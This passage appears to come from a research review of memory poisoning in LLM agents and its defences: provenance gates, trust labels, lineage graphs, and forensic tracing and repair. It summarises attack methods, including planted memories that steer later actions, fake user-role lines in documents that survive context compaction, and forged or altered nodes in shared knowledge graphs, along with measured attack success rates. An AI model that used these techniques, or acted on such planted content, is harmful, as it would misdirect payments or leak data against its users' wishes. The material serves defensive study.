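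### Hiding memories until someone confirms them

*PerMIT* describes a stricter design in which the acting model can't read untrusted memories at all. A quarantined reader searches them and returns a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the contents. To use the contents, the acting model has to send them through a gate. The gate shows a person or another model the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and that reviewer approves or rejects the value.

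The paper proves two properties, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified the core of both. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool in exactly that form. Second, untrusted memory can influence the acting model only through what the gate displays. If two runs have the same user input, starting conditions, gate displays and gate decisions, the acting model behaves identically in both, even if their hidden memories differ. Both proofs assume that the labels and displays are accurate.

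Neither theorem guarantees that an approved account number is correct. An approval also covers only the value and the tool, not the purpose. If the owner approves the new account for one supplier, the assistant could later use the same number to pay another supplier without asking again.

The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which one untrusted tool result plants a memory meant to make the agent leak data later. The table compares PerMIT with an undefended agent that retrieves passages by similarity. Utility is a score out of 100 that combines seven abilities.

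| Model | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: PerMIT, everything approved | Attack success: PerMIT, model checks itself | Utility: undefended | Utility: PerMIT, model checks itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

Few attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything, so the benchmark hardly tests how well a checker spots bad values. The utility gains probably come from the quarantined reader, which can work through a large store, rather than from the security rules. Comparing the gate with a simulated user who always decides correctly gives a fairer measure of how much it reduces utility. Against that baseline, having the model check itself lowered utility by one to seven points.

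PerMIT also lets users share approvals. After enough people have approved an entry for a given tool, others can use it without checking it themselves. In a simulated community of 120 users, this reduced the number of approvals each person had to give by 2.36 on average, or 38%. Sharing is safe only if reviewers judge entries independently, because ten firms that all trust the same forged email provide little more evidence than one.

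### Labels shown and labels enforced

Motwani compared visible labels with enforced ones on the same tasks. Six models each acted as a back-office assistant for 60 sessions, handling details such as payout accounts and billing contacts for invented companies. In each run, the user stated 20 details directly. Outside documents contained 15 genuine details that the user never stated, along with 30 planted items. Ten of the planted items told the agent to take an extra action, ten contradicted something the user had said, and ten filled a gap in what the agent knew. Each model did five runs, for a total of 150 planted items per model.

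In one condition, the agent had an ordinary store with no record of sources. In another, it saw trust labels but nothing enforced them. In the enforced condition, the runtime followed these rules:

- It never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones.
- A value from the user outranked any other.
- An untrusted memory couldn't start an action.
- An action that used an untrusted value needed the user's confirmation, after which the value counted as the user's own.

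The simulated user approved every correct value and mistakenly approved one in ten planted values. An attack counted as successful if a later action used the planted value or followed the planted instruction.

| Model | Planted items saved without a defence | Harm: no defence | Harm: labels shown | Harm: labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
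| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the variation came from what each model chose to save. Caution at that stage also excluded genuine data, since GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight real payout accounts that arrived in outside documents.

Visible labels worked whenever the model had a trusted alternative. In all 990 cases where a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one, it chose the trusted one. When only untrusted entries were available for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku used them in none of 566 cases, but GPT-6.1 Terra used them in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349. Motwani suggests that vendors' training may explain why some models follow labels, but didn't test this.

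In these results, the effect of visible labels depends on the model, which helps explain why written cues failed in Xu and colleagues' study while visible labels worked elsewhere. A firm that relied on visible labels would have to retest them after every model update, whereas a gate applies the same rule to any model.

The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a skilled attacker could probably achieve higher rates than those measured without enforcement. The gate's rules apply however a text is worded, but their effect still depends on the person who answers the gate's questions.

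### Why every model fell to 86%

Motwani also ran the same work with the planted items removed. The table shows what happened to requests that had a known right answer.

| Model | Correct without asking: no defence | Correct without asking: labels shown | Correct without asking: enforced | Correct after a confirmation: enforced | Model asked the user: enforced | Detail missing: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
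| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

The workload explains the identical 86% figure under enforcement. Each run had 105 such requests and 15 genuine facts that arrived only from outside. The first time an action depended on one of those facts, the runtime required one exchange with the user, and after that it treated the fact as the user's own. Fifteen of the 105 requests (14%) therefore needed an exchange, and the other 86% did not.

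The number of questions put to the user therefore grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, not with the number of requests. If the same 15 facts had served 1,050 requests, only 1.4% would have involved the user. The models differed mainly in whether the question came from the model or the runtime. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku generated the question themselves in response to the untrusted label. Llama always proposed the value, so the runtime had to request confirmation. Some details were missing because untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions or the model had never saved them.

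The 86% may make lineage tracking look worse than it is, because Motwani's runtime marked everything the agent learned from a session's outside documents as coming from all of them. Finer tracking would flag fewer facts. But the figure is also too favorable, because no fact in the workload ever changed. If a supplier really did change banks, the rule that the user's own statements outrank everything else would keep the old account number the user once typed in. The assistant could then pay the wrong account without raising any question.

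### Repeated questions after merging

Visible labels without enforcement caused more trouble than the gate for every model except Llama and GPT-6.1 Terra. The cause was consolidation, in which the memory system merged entries on the same subject every five sessions. Suppose the assistant has an untrusted note of a supplier's account number and asks the owner, who confirms it. Consolidation then merges the owner's answer with the untrusted note, and the merged entry takes the untrusted label and its expiry date. The next time the assistant needs the number, it sees an untrusted entry and asks again.

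Many of the models' exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied: 80 of 155 for Gemini, 55 of 130 for Sonnet and 54 of 129 for Haiku. When enforcement kept trusted and untrusted entries apart, no model needed the same detail twice.

Merging also weakened security. When a planted value contradicted the user's, the merge could remove the trusted entry that the model would otherwise have preferred. Giving a merged entry the label of its least trusted parent, as MemLineage's rule would, is cautious, but the user's statement also needs to be kept as a separate entry.

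### Careless approvals

A confirmation protects the firm only if the owner sometimes says no. Motwani varied how often the simulated user approved a planted value:

| Model | Harm if the user never approves one | One in ten | Three in ten | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
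| The other three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's figure stayed well below half even with the most careless user. The rules already block planted instructions and give priority to the user's own value where there is one, so normally only the items that supply a missing value, a third of the total, should lead to a confirmation. The three models that never proposed an untrusted value for an action gave the user nothing to approve.

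Real people could easily do worse than the simulated user. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading. The simulated user always knew the right answer when a model asked an open question. A real owner who doesn't remember the supplier's account number may look it up in the mailbox, find the forged email and give the fraudster's number to the assistant, which would store it as the owner's statement.

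## How can lineage be lost, forged or poisoned?

A gate can hold back a payment to the supplier's new account only if the runtime still has a record that the account number came from an outside email. The agent can lose this record when it paraphrases the email. An attacker can also forge the record or add false entries to the lineage graph.

### Summaries that look like the agent's own notes

Xu and colleagues, who designed the PPMF gate, use the term "memory provenance laundering" for the way consolidation can make a stranger's text look like user history. In their example, a web page recommends resuming a particular workflow whenever someone sets up monitoring. The agent condenses the page into a note that presents the workflow as the user's own. The note contains no suspicious wording and doesn't mention the page, so in a later session the advice looks like the user's established habit.

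In one test, six fairly small open-weight models wrote memories from tasks based on AgentDojo. The prompt asked for helpful memories but didn't ask the models to keep track of sources. For every model, at least 95.8% of the malicious cases produced a memory that presented outside content as the user's history, a normal workflow or something like a confirmation. This didn't always cause harm. With the memories that Qwen2.5-14B wrote, the agent took the unauthorised action in 49% of cases. A content filter cut attack success from 93% to 20% on one set of synthetic attacks, but had no effect on another set with more indirect wording.

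*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or preference. In the other, the same claim comes only from a tool, an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. The agent then gets a task involving an action that depends on the claim, and it should take that action only if the user made the claim.

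The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and Letta, with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source had. The other combination avoided this only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 8.2% with the source intact and saved 17.8% in a form that implied more authority. About two thirds of the saved claims therefore lost the limits on their use.

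When the researchers marked a claim so that the models would keep it, the models upgraded 55.8% of the unauthorised claims. Adding an instruction to preserve who had said something, and how firmly, reduced this to 9.9%. Once the source is lost, a later model can't recover it from the text. Given memories without source information, seven models acted on 50.3% of the unauthorised claims and 49.4% of the authorised ones.

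Ordinary bugs can also destroy provenance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a product whose merging step rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields. The step silently dropped any provenance field not on the list, including one that another team relied on. The developers now have an automated test that checks whether merging preserves these fields.

### Hearsay stored as fact

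Rewriting can also remove the speaker's doubts. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how memory systems store casual remarks that a colleague had become an administrator. Two products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned all five versions of the remark into a flat statement about the colleague's access rights, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. Zep, which stores memories in a graph, did better on remarks with "probably" but recorded 11 of 12 rumours as fact.

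Kwon then gave five models a single false sentence about the colleague's rights and had them decide on access requests. When the sentence was confident, every model wrongly granted the same 81% of requests, and adding a forged reference to an official record made no difference. Most models were much more careful when the sentence contained "probably", but four of the five treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion.

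Adding an "unverified" tag to a confident memory reduced wrong approvals but did not eliminate them. A firm instruction to distrust the memory made the models refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Providing a second source worked better, and the three models tested made no mistakes when they could consult a reliable staff directory.

These were small, constructed tests, so the percentages don't estimate how often such errors happen in practice. The tests do show that the errors don't require an attacker. When the colleague had once been an administrator and the store never received the correction, the agent still granted about 70% of the requests. Kwon also had the memory writer preserve the speaker's uncertainty, which cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10%. This would do little against the forged supplier email, because a forger can sound certain.

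### Forged messages from the user

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, October 2026) describes an attack that makes outside text appear to come from the user when a coding agent compacts its context. The agents' runtimes initially store each message's role, such as user or tool, in a separate field. Before compaction, some runtimes join all the messages into one text and mark each with a written label for its role. They don't neutralise identical labels inside a file or web page, so a document can contain a line that looks like a message from the user, and the summarising model lists it among the user's instructions.

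This forgery works even when the model follows its instructions. The model is supposed to record what the user asked for, but the runtime removes the information that would expose the forgery before the model reads the text.

| How the runtime passes on the conversation | Agents tested | Forged message recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| One text with written role labels | pi, opencode, Cline, Aider, OpenHands | 87% to 100% |
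| Separate messages with a role field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% |

The agents that kept roles separate often included the forged line in their summaries, but attributed it to a document. These tests ran each agent's real summarising prompt on synthetic conversations and reproduced how its runtime passes messages on.

Dabirsiaghi also tested whether a forged approval would lead an agent to run the attacker's command. The agent nearly always ran it after short conversations, but only in about 20% to 40% of runs when the context was as full as in real use. In live sessions with pi, the attack worked about half the time, and the command never ran in matching sessions without the forged line. Neither the test agent nor pi had a control that could block commands. Codex's default settings would block a command that needs the internet, even if the model accepted the forged approval.

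An instruction to ignore injected text stopped only 13% to 25% of forgeries. A check in ordinary code compared everything the summary attributed to the user with the user's real messages, which the runtime still had. It caught 77% of forgeries and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. The simplest fix is to neutralise role labels in outside text before joining the messages.

An attacker could use the same method to include a fake confirmation from the owner in a forged supplier email. A gate that relied on the summary would then let the payment through, but PPMF's gate would block it because it reads confirmations from the runtime's own records.

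### When everything becomes untrusted

One way to prevent laundering is to give each new memory the lowest trust level of anything that might have influenced it. Zhan and colleagues tested an extreme version of this rule, in which every memory received the strictest label anywhere in the history that the system was consolidating, even if the memory came from somewhere else.

| Labels on the memories | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
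|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Strictest in the whole history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Correct label for each memory | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The average of 5.1% is misleading because nearly all of it comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which often ignored the labels and completed 35% of the authorised tasks. The other six models completed almost none. A single outside document in a long history made everything the user had said unusable. MemLineage's coarse marking, which treats everything in view as a parent, could have nearly the same effect if the agent usually has outside material in its context. The test doesn't show what would happen if each entry took the strictest label of only its own sources.

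A more precise method worked much better. A model picked out the message that best supported each memory, and code derived the label from that message's role. In a test that ran from writing a memory to acting on it, this reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and left task completion at about 40%. But the labelling model reads the outside text, and the histories weren't designed to mislead it. A label based on one main source also poorly describes a summary that combines several.

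### Louck's argument for binding authority to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a defence is unsound if it relies on evidence the attacker can change. The argument treats a defence $D$ as a rule that gives each memory $x$ one of three levels of authority: untrusted, agent or trusted, from lowest to highest. The defence is malleable if some memory $x$ and some series of laundering steps $\tau$ satisfy

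$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x).$$

In other words, laundering raises the memory's authority without the consent of anyone trusted. Louck considers three kinds of laundering step:

- In self-summarisation, the agent rewrites outside text as its own note.
- In a trusted-tool echo, a tool that the agent trusts returns the attacker's content.
- In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants several items that agree with one another.

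The security requirement is that no untrusted item may cause a consequential action unless at least $k$ independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that particular action. Louck wrote a small model of an agent with three memory slots, at most two sessions and $k = 2$. A program then examined every state the model could reach, with these results:

- If the gate decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation link that rewriting can alter, the requirement fails. The program found a sequence in which the agent stores outside text, rewrites it and acts on it.
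- If the runtime doesn't record the origin when it writes the memory, the requirement fails too.
- If the runtime records the origin at that point and passes it on to everything derived from the memory, the requirement holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

The program also checked that no single step can break a condition that implies the requirement. Louck argues by hand that this extends the result to any number of memories and sessions, but the general case has no complete machine-checked proof.

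All of this assumes that the runtime labels every origin correctly, based on an authenticated channel, and that the attacker can't forge the label or the user's approval. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found would violate this assumption, since they put a company's text where the user normally types. Karunanidhi assumed in ranking experiments that attackers can't raise their own trust level, but accepts that Louck's argument calls this into question.

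*SMSR* (2026) separately proves, under an assumption about how the search measures similarity, that an attacker can always construct a harmful entry that passes a fixed filter if the filter judges only the query and the text at retrieval. It too concludes that the system has to record provenance when it writes the memory.

### Does the argument apply to MemLineage?

The negative result about lineage follows almost directly from the model's rules, which let rewriting erase the link between a note and its source. It applies to any system where rewriting can erase that link, but it doesn't show that every lineage system works this way. Louck accepts that a lineage system whose origin labels nobody could remove would be an instance of the proposed design. The proposed design also needs a form of lineage, because a note can inherit distrust only if the runtime tracks what went into it.

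MemLineage is vulnerable to laundering when a model estimates influence, because the attacker's text may cause that model to give the text a low weight. Coarse marking avoids this but may cause the loss of usefulness that Zhan and colleagues measured.

Louck compared the design with four alternatives on eight models. The lineage entry in the table is a simplified rule in the style of MemLineage, not MemLineage itself. The rule allows an action unless a link to an untrusted source survives.

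| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, if trusted sources confirm them | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, if no source confirms them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage rule | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow rule that assumes a clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
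| Origin recorded at writing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These results mostly confirm that each rule behaves as its definition implies. The simplified lineage rule was bound to fail against self-summarisation, because the test removed the link and the rule treats anything without one as trusted. In a smaller test, Louck changed the rule to treat memories of unclear origin as untrusted. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but the rule then blocked every legitimate action based on such memories. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

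Trusted tools are hard to handle in any design. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that attack success returned to 100% when poisoned data passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's trust level. Keeping a record of the data's original source as it passes through the tool would bring attack success back to zero, but the paper leaves this to future work. Louck gives a tool's output the lowest trust level of anything the agent passed into the tool. This wouldn't help if the firm's accounting software had imported the forged number from the email by itself.

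### How corroboration can raise trust

In Louck's design, an untrusted fact can still become usable if at least two trusted sources confirm it. Those sources must have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. A supplier register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two copies of the same email would not. If there are too few sources, the owner can give a single-use approval for one exact payment. The approval specifies the account number and amount, so no one can swap the number afterwards.

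Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources:

| Sources under the attacker's control | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share an administrator or data source, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share an administrator or data source, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |

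However, the rule requires confirmation only for values from untrusted memories. An account number that comes straight from a trusted tool needs none, so a fraudster who controlled the supplier register could still misdirect a payment. Genuine changes of account number would often need the owner's approval, since the firm's register would contain the old number until somebody updated it. Louck doesn't know how often routine actions have two independent sources.

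Correct labels on individual messages can also mislead when other messages are missing. Suppose the owner approves the new account, then withdraws the approval ten minutes later. If compaction keeps only the approval, its origin is genuine but the agent no longer has permission to pay. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) addresses this with a gate that proceeds only if it has every message the user sent in the session, once each and in the original order.

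### Retrievals that leave no trace

A context graph also needs a record that the agent retrieved a memory before acting. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied attacks in which a poisoned memory makes an agent send information to an attacker. When the agent could get the poisoned content only by calling a memory tool, the log showed that it retrieved the content before sending the information in all 289 successful attacks in the main analysis.

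A log of tool calls doesn't record a retrieval when the runtime adds memories to the context by itself. In an imitation of MINJA using GPT-4.1, the log contained a retrieval in all 80 successful attacks that used a memory tool, and in none of the 141 where the runtime supplied the memory. Hermes supplies its memories this way, and so does OpenClaw with its file of durable facts. A graph built only from tool calls would have no edge from such a poisoned memory to the payment it caused. Developers can fix this by having the runtime log its own retrievals, and software monitoring standards already define an event for this.

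An earlier version of the paper recommended using the retrieval pattern as a first filter, then checking the recipient. Leong has withdrawn this advice. The evidence against the filter is its false alarms, not the retrievals it misses. Across 13 models, the pattern flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless cases, including every one in which the agent looked something up in memory and then sent a message. If 1% of cases were attacks, fewer than one alarm in 25 would be correct. The pattern and the recipient check together still flagged 45% of legitimate emails.

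The bookkeeping assistant would produce the same pattern whenever it looked up an account number and paid a bill. The edge from the memory to the payment is useful only if the runtime also has a record of where the memory came from.

### Conflicting facts in a memory graph

Some memory systems store facts as a graph. A supplier and its account number might be two nodes, joined by a relation such as "is paid at". The system extracts relations from new text, merges different names for the same thing and standardises the relation names. Two statements about the supplier's account are therefore connected to the same supplier node, even if they give different numbers.

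*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this process in a memory that several users share. The attacker, an ordinary user who can't see or edit the graph, sends a message from which the system will extract a false relation with the same subject and type as the true one. When another user later asks about that subject, the system retrieves both relations and leaves the model to choose between them.

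They tested the attack on Mem0 with medical questions, shopping advice and workplace tools. It succeeded in 93.8% of cases on average, compared with 43.5% for the best earlier attack, which they had adapted to this setting. When the system retrieved a false relation, that relation ranked first 91.6% of the time. Performance on unrelated tasks barely changed, so users would have little reason to suspect that the memory was damaged.

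These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew roughly what the victim would ask and what the right answer was. The researchers had also disabled Mem0's ordinary text search, so the model saw only relations from the graph. But the attack also worked on Graphiti, succeeding in 80% of cases in a smaller test.

As a defence, Luo and colleagues had a model reword the attacker's message before storage. On a smaller sample, average attack success stayed at 91.3%, because the new wording usually expressed the same false relation. They also propose, but haven't tested, recording the provenance of every relation, checking whether its writer is allowed to change that kind of fact, resolving conflicts and limiting which users can see a disputed relation.

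### False entries in a trusted database

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) assume a stronger attacker who can write directly to a graph that agents consult. They used a working database that describes a company's software in 42 million nodes. In one scenario, three false nodes describe a security check that doesn't exist in the code. An agent that queries the graph can reason correctly from these nodes and still conclude that the software is safe.

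Nine models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials when asked whether the software had protection against a particular attack, though a few answers included caveats. When three of these models were asked an open question about the software's security, they accepted the claim in 3% to 55% of trials. Crude forgeries with suspicious names never succeeded in the main tool-use tests. Models also resisted most attempts to make them recommend obviously unsafe code.

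An attacker can also alter a few fields of a genuine node. Three models accepted such changes in at least 96.6% of trials, even when they could compare the old and new versions, because software records change constantly. A change to a supplier's account number is unusual, but it isn't suspicious in itself either.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested several defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
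| Giving agents' tools read-only access to the graph | Blocks changes through those tools, but not through other routes |
| Letting the agent search the source code as well | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% |
| Stronger warnings in the system prompt | No effect |
| Asking the model to reconsider the evidence | Flagged clean data as often as poisoned data |
| Asking whether an attacker planted a particular node | Caught 97% to 100% in tool-use tests, but someone must already suspect that node |
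| Showing the graph's history | Exposed new nodes, but not altered fields |

The source-code search worked because the attacker hadn't changed the code, and an attacker who could alter both sources might defeat it. The test was small, with at most ten trials for each of three models. The researchers also propose a signature that links each entry to the event that created it, but haven't tested this.

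The attack targeted a graph of facts, not a lineage record. An attacker with similar access to a lineage graph could change the forged account number's trust label or delete its link to the email. MemLineage's signatures would expose either change unless the attacker also had a valid key.

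## Can poisoned memories be traced and removed?

Suppose the firm has no gate, and in April the assistant pays the invoice into the fraudster's account. In May, the real supplier complains that the money never arrived. The owner has to find out why the assistant used that account number and remove anything in its memory that could cause the same mistake again.

### The steps of an investigation

If the runtime has kept a context graph, an investigator can proceed as follows:

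1. Suspend the assistant's access to the bank, and copy the memory store and logs so that the repair doesn't destroy evidence.
2. Walk back from the payment. It leads to the March summary of supplier details, then to a note with the new account number, and then to an outside email. The graph can't show that the email was forged, so the investigator phones the supplier, who denies sending it.
3. Walk forward from the email. This leads to the same note and summary, but also to a list of payments due in May and a saved routine for paying suppliers. Neither contributed to the April payment, so the walk back missed them.
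4. Quarantine all four entries, which keeps them available for inspection but out of the assistant's searches.
5. Delete the note, and rebuild the other entries from the remaining notes and the number the supplier gave by phone.
6. Give the assistant the April request again, with a dummy bank, and check which account it proposes. Do the same for the May payments.

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived entries or on testing agents after they resume learning. They point out that one successful path is enough to show that an attack works, but a recovery must cover every place where the bad influence could return.

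### Why the model may get the blame

An investigator who blames the model for a failure may never check the agent's memory. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company where three agents prepare reports for the board. The reports start to include customers' identification numbers, which company policy forbids. The company tests and retrains the model, and the problem disappears until the next reporting cycle. The cause is a document that someone uploaded to the agents' shared store three months earlier. It looks like a compliance policy, and the agents follow it.

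Ahad and colleagues then tested whether automated tools would make the same mistake. They took 64 failures caused by a planted document and applied three existing methods for finding a failure's cause from an agent's logs.

| How the method reads the log | Verdict on the 64 failures |
|---|---|
| All at once | Memory in 32, model in 32 |
| By repeatedly halving it | Model in all 64 |
| Step by step | "Memory ambiguous" in all 64 |

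The paper's abstract mentions only the method that found the model at fault every time. The step-by-step method's result would at least give a careful investigator a reason to check the memory, though Ahad and colleagues expect most companies would retrain the model anyway.

They also argue that any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could equally have come from a badly trained agent with a clean one. If so, auditors who only observe the model's behaviour cannot tell the two apart. But investigators often have other evidence. For 59 of 65 planted documents that caused harm and passed the two most relevant filters, the model's written reasoning cited the document as its authority, so anyone who read that reasoning would have known which document to check.

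Investigators can also trace a poisoned memory by removing entries and rerunning the work. Ahad and colleagues removed one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often. If the violation disappeared, they concluded that the removed entry had caused it. This method identified the right entry in 21 of the 24 attacks where the harm could be reproduced, and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. In the other three attacks, the model kept including patient identifiers even without the planted document. Ahad and colleagues attributed this to medical vocabulary in the agents' earlier outputs, which the system had saved to the same store.

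Removing entries one at a time also fails when either of two poisoned entries can cause the harm alone. Testing every combination in a store of $n$ entries could take $2^n$ reruns, which is impractical even for a small store. A context graph narrows the search to entries with a path to the wrong action. *MemAudit* (2026) lists similar limits for another method based on replaying events. The method needs logs of which memories the agent retrieved, and it becomes less effective once many poisoned memories reinforce one another.

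### Finding everything that came from the source

Deleting the forged email does not delete the note the assistant made from it. Motwani tested this at the end of each 60-session run by retracting every document that had contained a planted item. In the store that recorded no sources, 67% to 93% of the planted items the agent had saved remained, depending on the model. The rest had already been overwritten. When each entry included the identifiers of its source documents, none remained for any model.

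This is strong evidence for recording lineage, but the test assumed that the investigator already knew every bad document, which made the task easier. Motwani also didn't measure how many harmless memories the retraction removed. Because the runtime's source labels covered whole sessions, a genuine supplier's address could have disappeared along with a planted account number.

Existing memory systems do little to trace and remove poisoned memories by themselves. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM. After a source was deleted, corrected or replaced, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent.

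Their own system first withdraws everything that it can reach from the bad source, and only then decides what to rebuild. Each derived item $i$ has a value $w_i$ and a repair cost $c_i$. The system sets $x_i$ to 1 for the items it will rebuild and 0 for the others, so as to maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i, \qquad x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever rebuilding } i \text{ requires } j.$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalizes repair effort more heavily. For example, the condition on the right prevents the system from rebuilding the list of May payments before the summary that the list depends on. A rebuilt item returns to use only if it passes a validation check.

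With a complete record of influence, no affected item stayed in use, but this follows from the design. It is more informative to see how many of the candidates for repair the system managed to restore:

| Benchmark | After deleting a source | After correcting a source |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench (tool use) | 22.4% | 45.1% |
| MemoryArena (long-term memory) | 5.1% | 33.1% |

Many items can't be recomputed once their source is gone. The phone call to the supplier therefore helps with repair as well as diagnosis, because it provides a correct number to replace the forged one.

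Withdrawing everything derived from a bad memory may also be excessive. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that drew yes-or-no conclusions from 24 facts, six of them wrong at first. When they corrected a fact, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from it needed repair. For example, if a conclusion requires only one of two facts to be true, and both seemed true, correcting one of them doesn't change the conclusion. Leaving an outdated conclusion in memory did reduce accuracy on later questions, to 90.7%, compared with 99.6% after its removal.

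Chae and colleagues also had a language model record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following these links from a corrected fact missed about half of the items derived from it but found at least 95% of the wrong ones. Following the same number of random links found only about two thirds of the wrong ones. The model's links worked better because it nearly always recorded enough facts to guarantee the conclusion by themselves, a set the researchers call a certificate. For example, suppose a conclusion requires any two of four facts, and three are true. If the model records two of the true ones, the conclusion holds as long as those two remain true, even if the others change.

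An incomplete graph can therefore be good enough, at least for honest mistakes, because nobody tried to deceive the model that recorded the links. But almost every link mattered in a second test, where each answer depended on a chain of lookups. A supplier's account number is more like those lookups, because it rests on a single email.

### Removing poison without losing the rest

An empty store contains no poison, so a test of repair also has to count the harmless memories that survive. Munirathinam built a benchmark called PurgeBench, which puts 30 poisoned entries in a store, runs a recovery procedure and calculates

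$$\text{score} = \text{HarmonicMean}(E, U) \times R.$$

$E$ is the share of poison removed, $U$ measures how much useful memory remains, and $R$ measures resistance to the poison returning. If a procedure removes 90% of the poison and keeps 60% of the useful memory, the harmonic mean of $E$ and $U$ is 0.72, and an $R$ of 0.5 would reduce the score to 0.36. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero.

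The best of seven procedures deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. A set of OWASP content detectors scored only 0.036, because they look for injection patterns and leaked secrets, while the poison was plausible false statements. No automatic procedure could deal with poison inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source, such as a true note about a supplier's delivery times that also contains an instruction to use blue paper. Deleting the note would lose the delivery times. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to review and can preview a clean-up before making changes.

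PurgeBench is small, and deleting memories by source would probably score lower for an agent like the bookkeeping assistant, which gets most of its useful memories from outside.

MemSecBench, which follows attacks from the memory write to the harmful action, also tests repair. Chen, Xie and colleagues copied each successfully poisoned memory store and gave the agent the same neutral request to forget. The request didn't identify the bad entry, so the agent had to work out what to remove.

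| Outcome | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| The agent removed or neutralised the poison | 86.3% |
| All the required harmless memories survived | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In about 30% of cases, the agent dealt with the poison but lost something it should have kept. Across the 24 configurations, the share of cases in which the agent dealt with the poison without such a loss ranged from 21% to 93%. The lowest and highest shares both came from configurations that used the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agents and models, so choosing a particular memory system doesn't guarantee success.

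### Revoked memories that still come back

When newer information replaces a fact, some memory systems keep the old fact and mark it as invalid. This preserves history for auditors, but it protects the agent only if searches take the mark into account. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems with pairs of policies. In one pair, the old policy lets a single reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement forbids this. Nine models then had to decide what to do.

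The systems failed in different ways:

- Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 never marked the old policy as revoked when they had to infer the change from ordinary text.
- Zep sometimes marked it but didn't pass the mark on to the application.
- Graphiti, and Mem0 with one default setting changed, exposed the mark but returned the old policy anyway.

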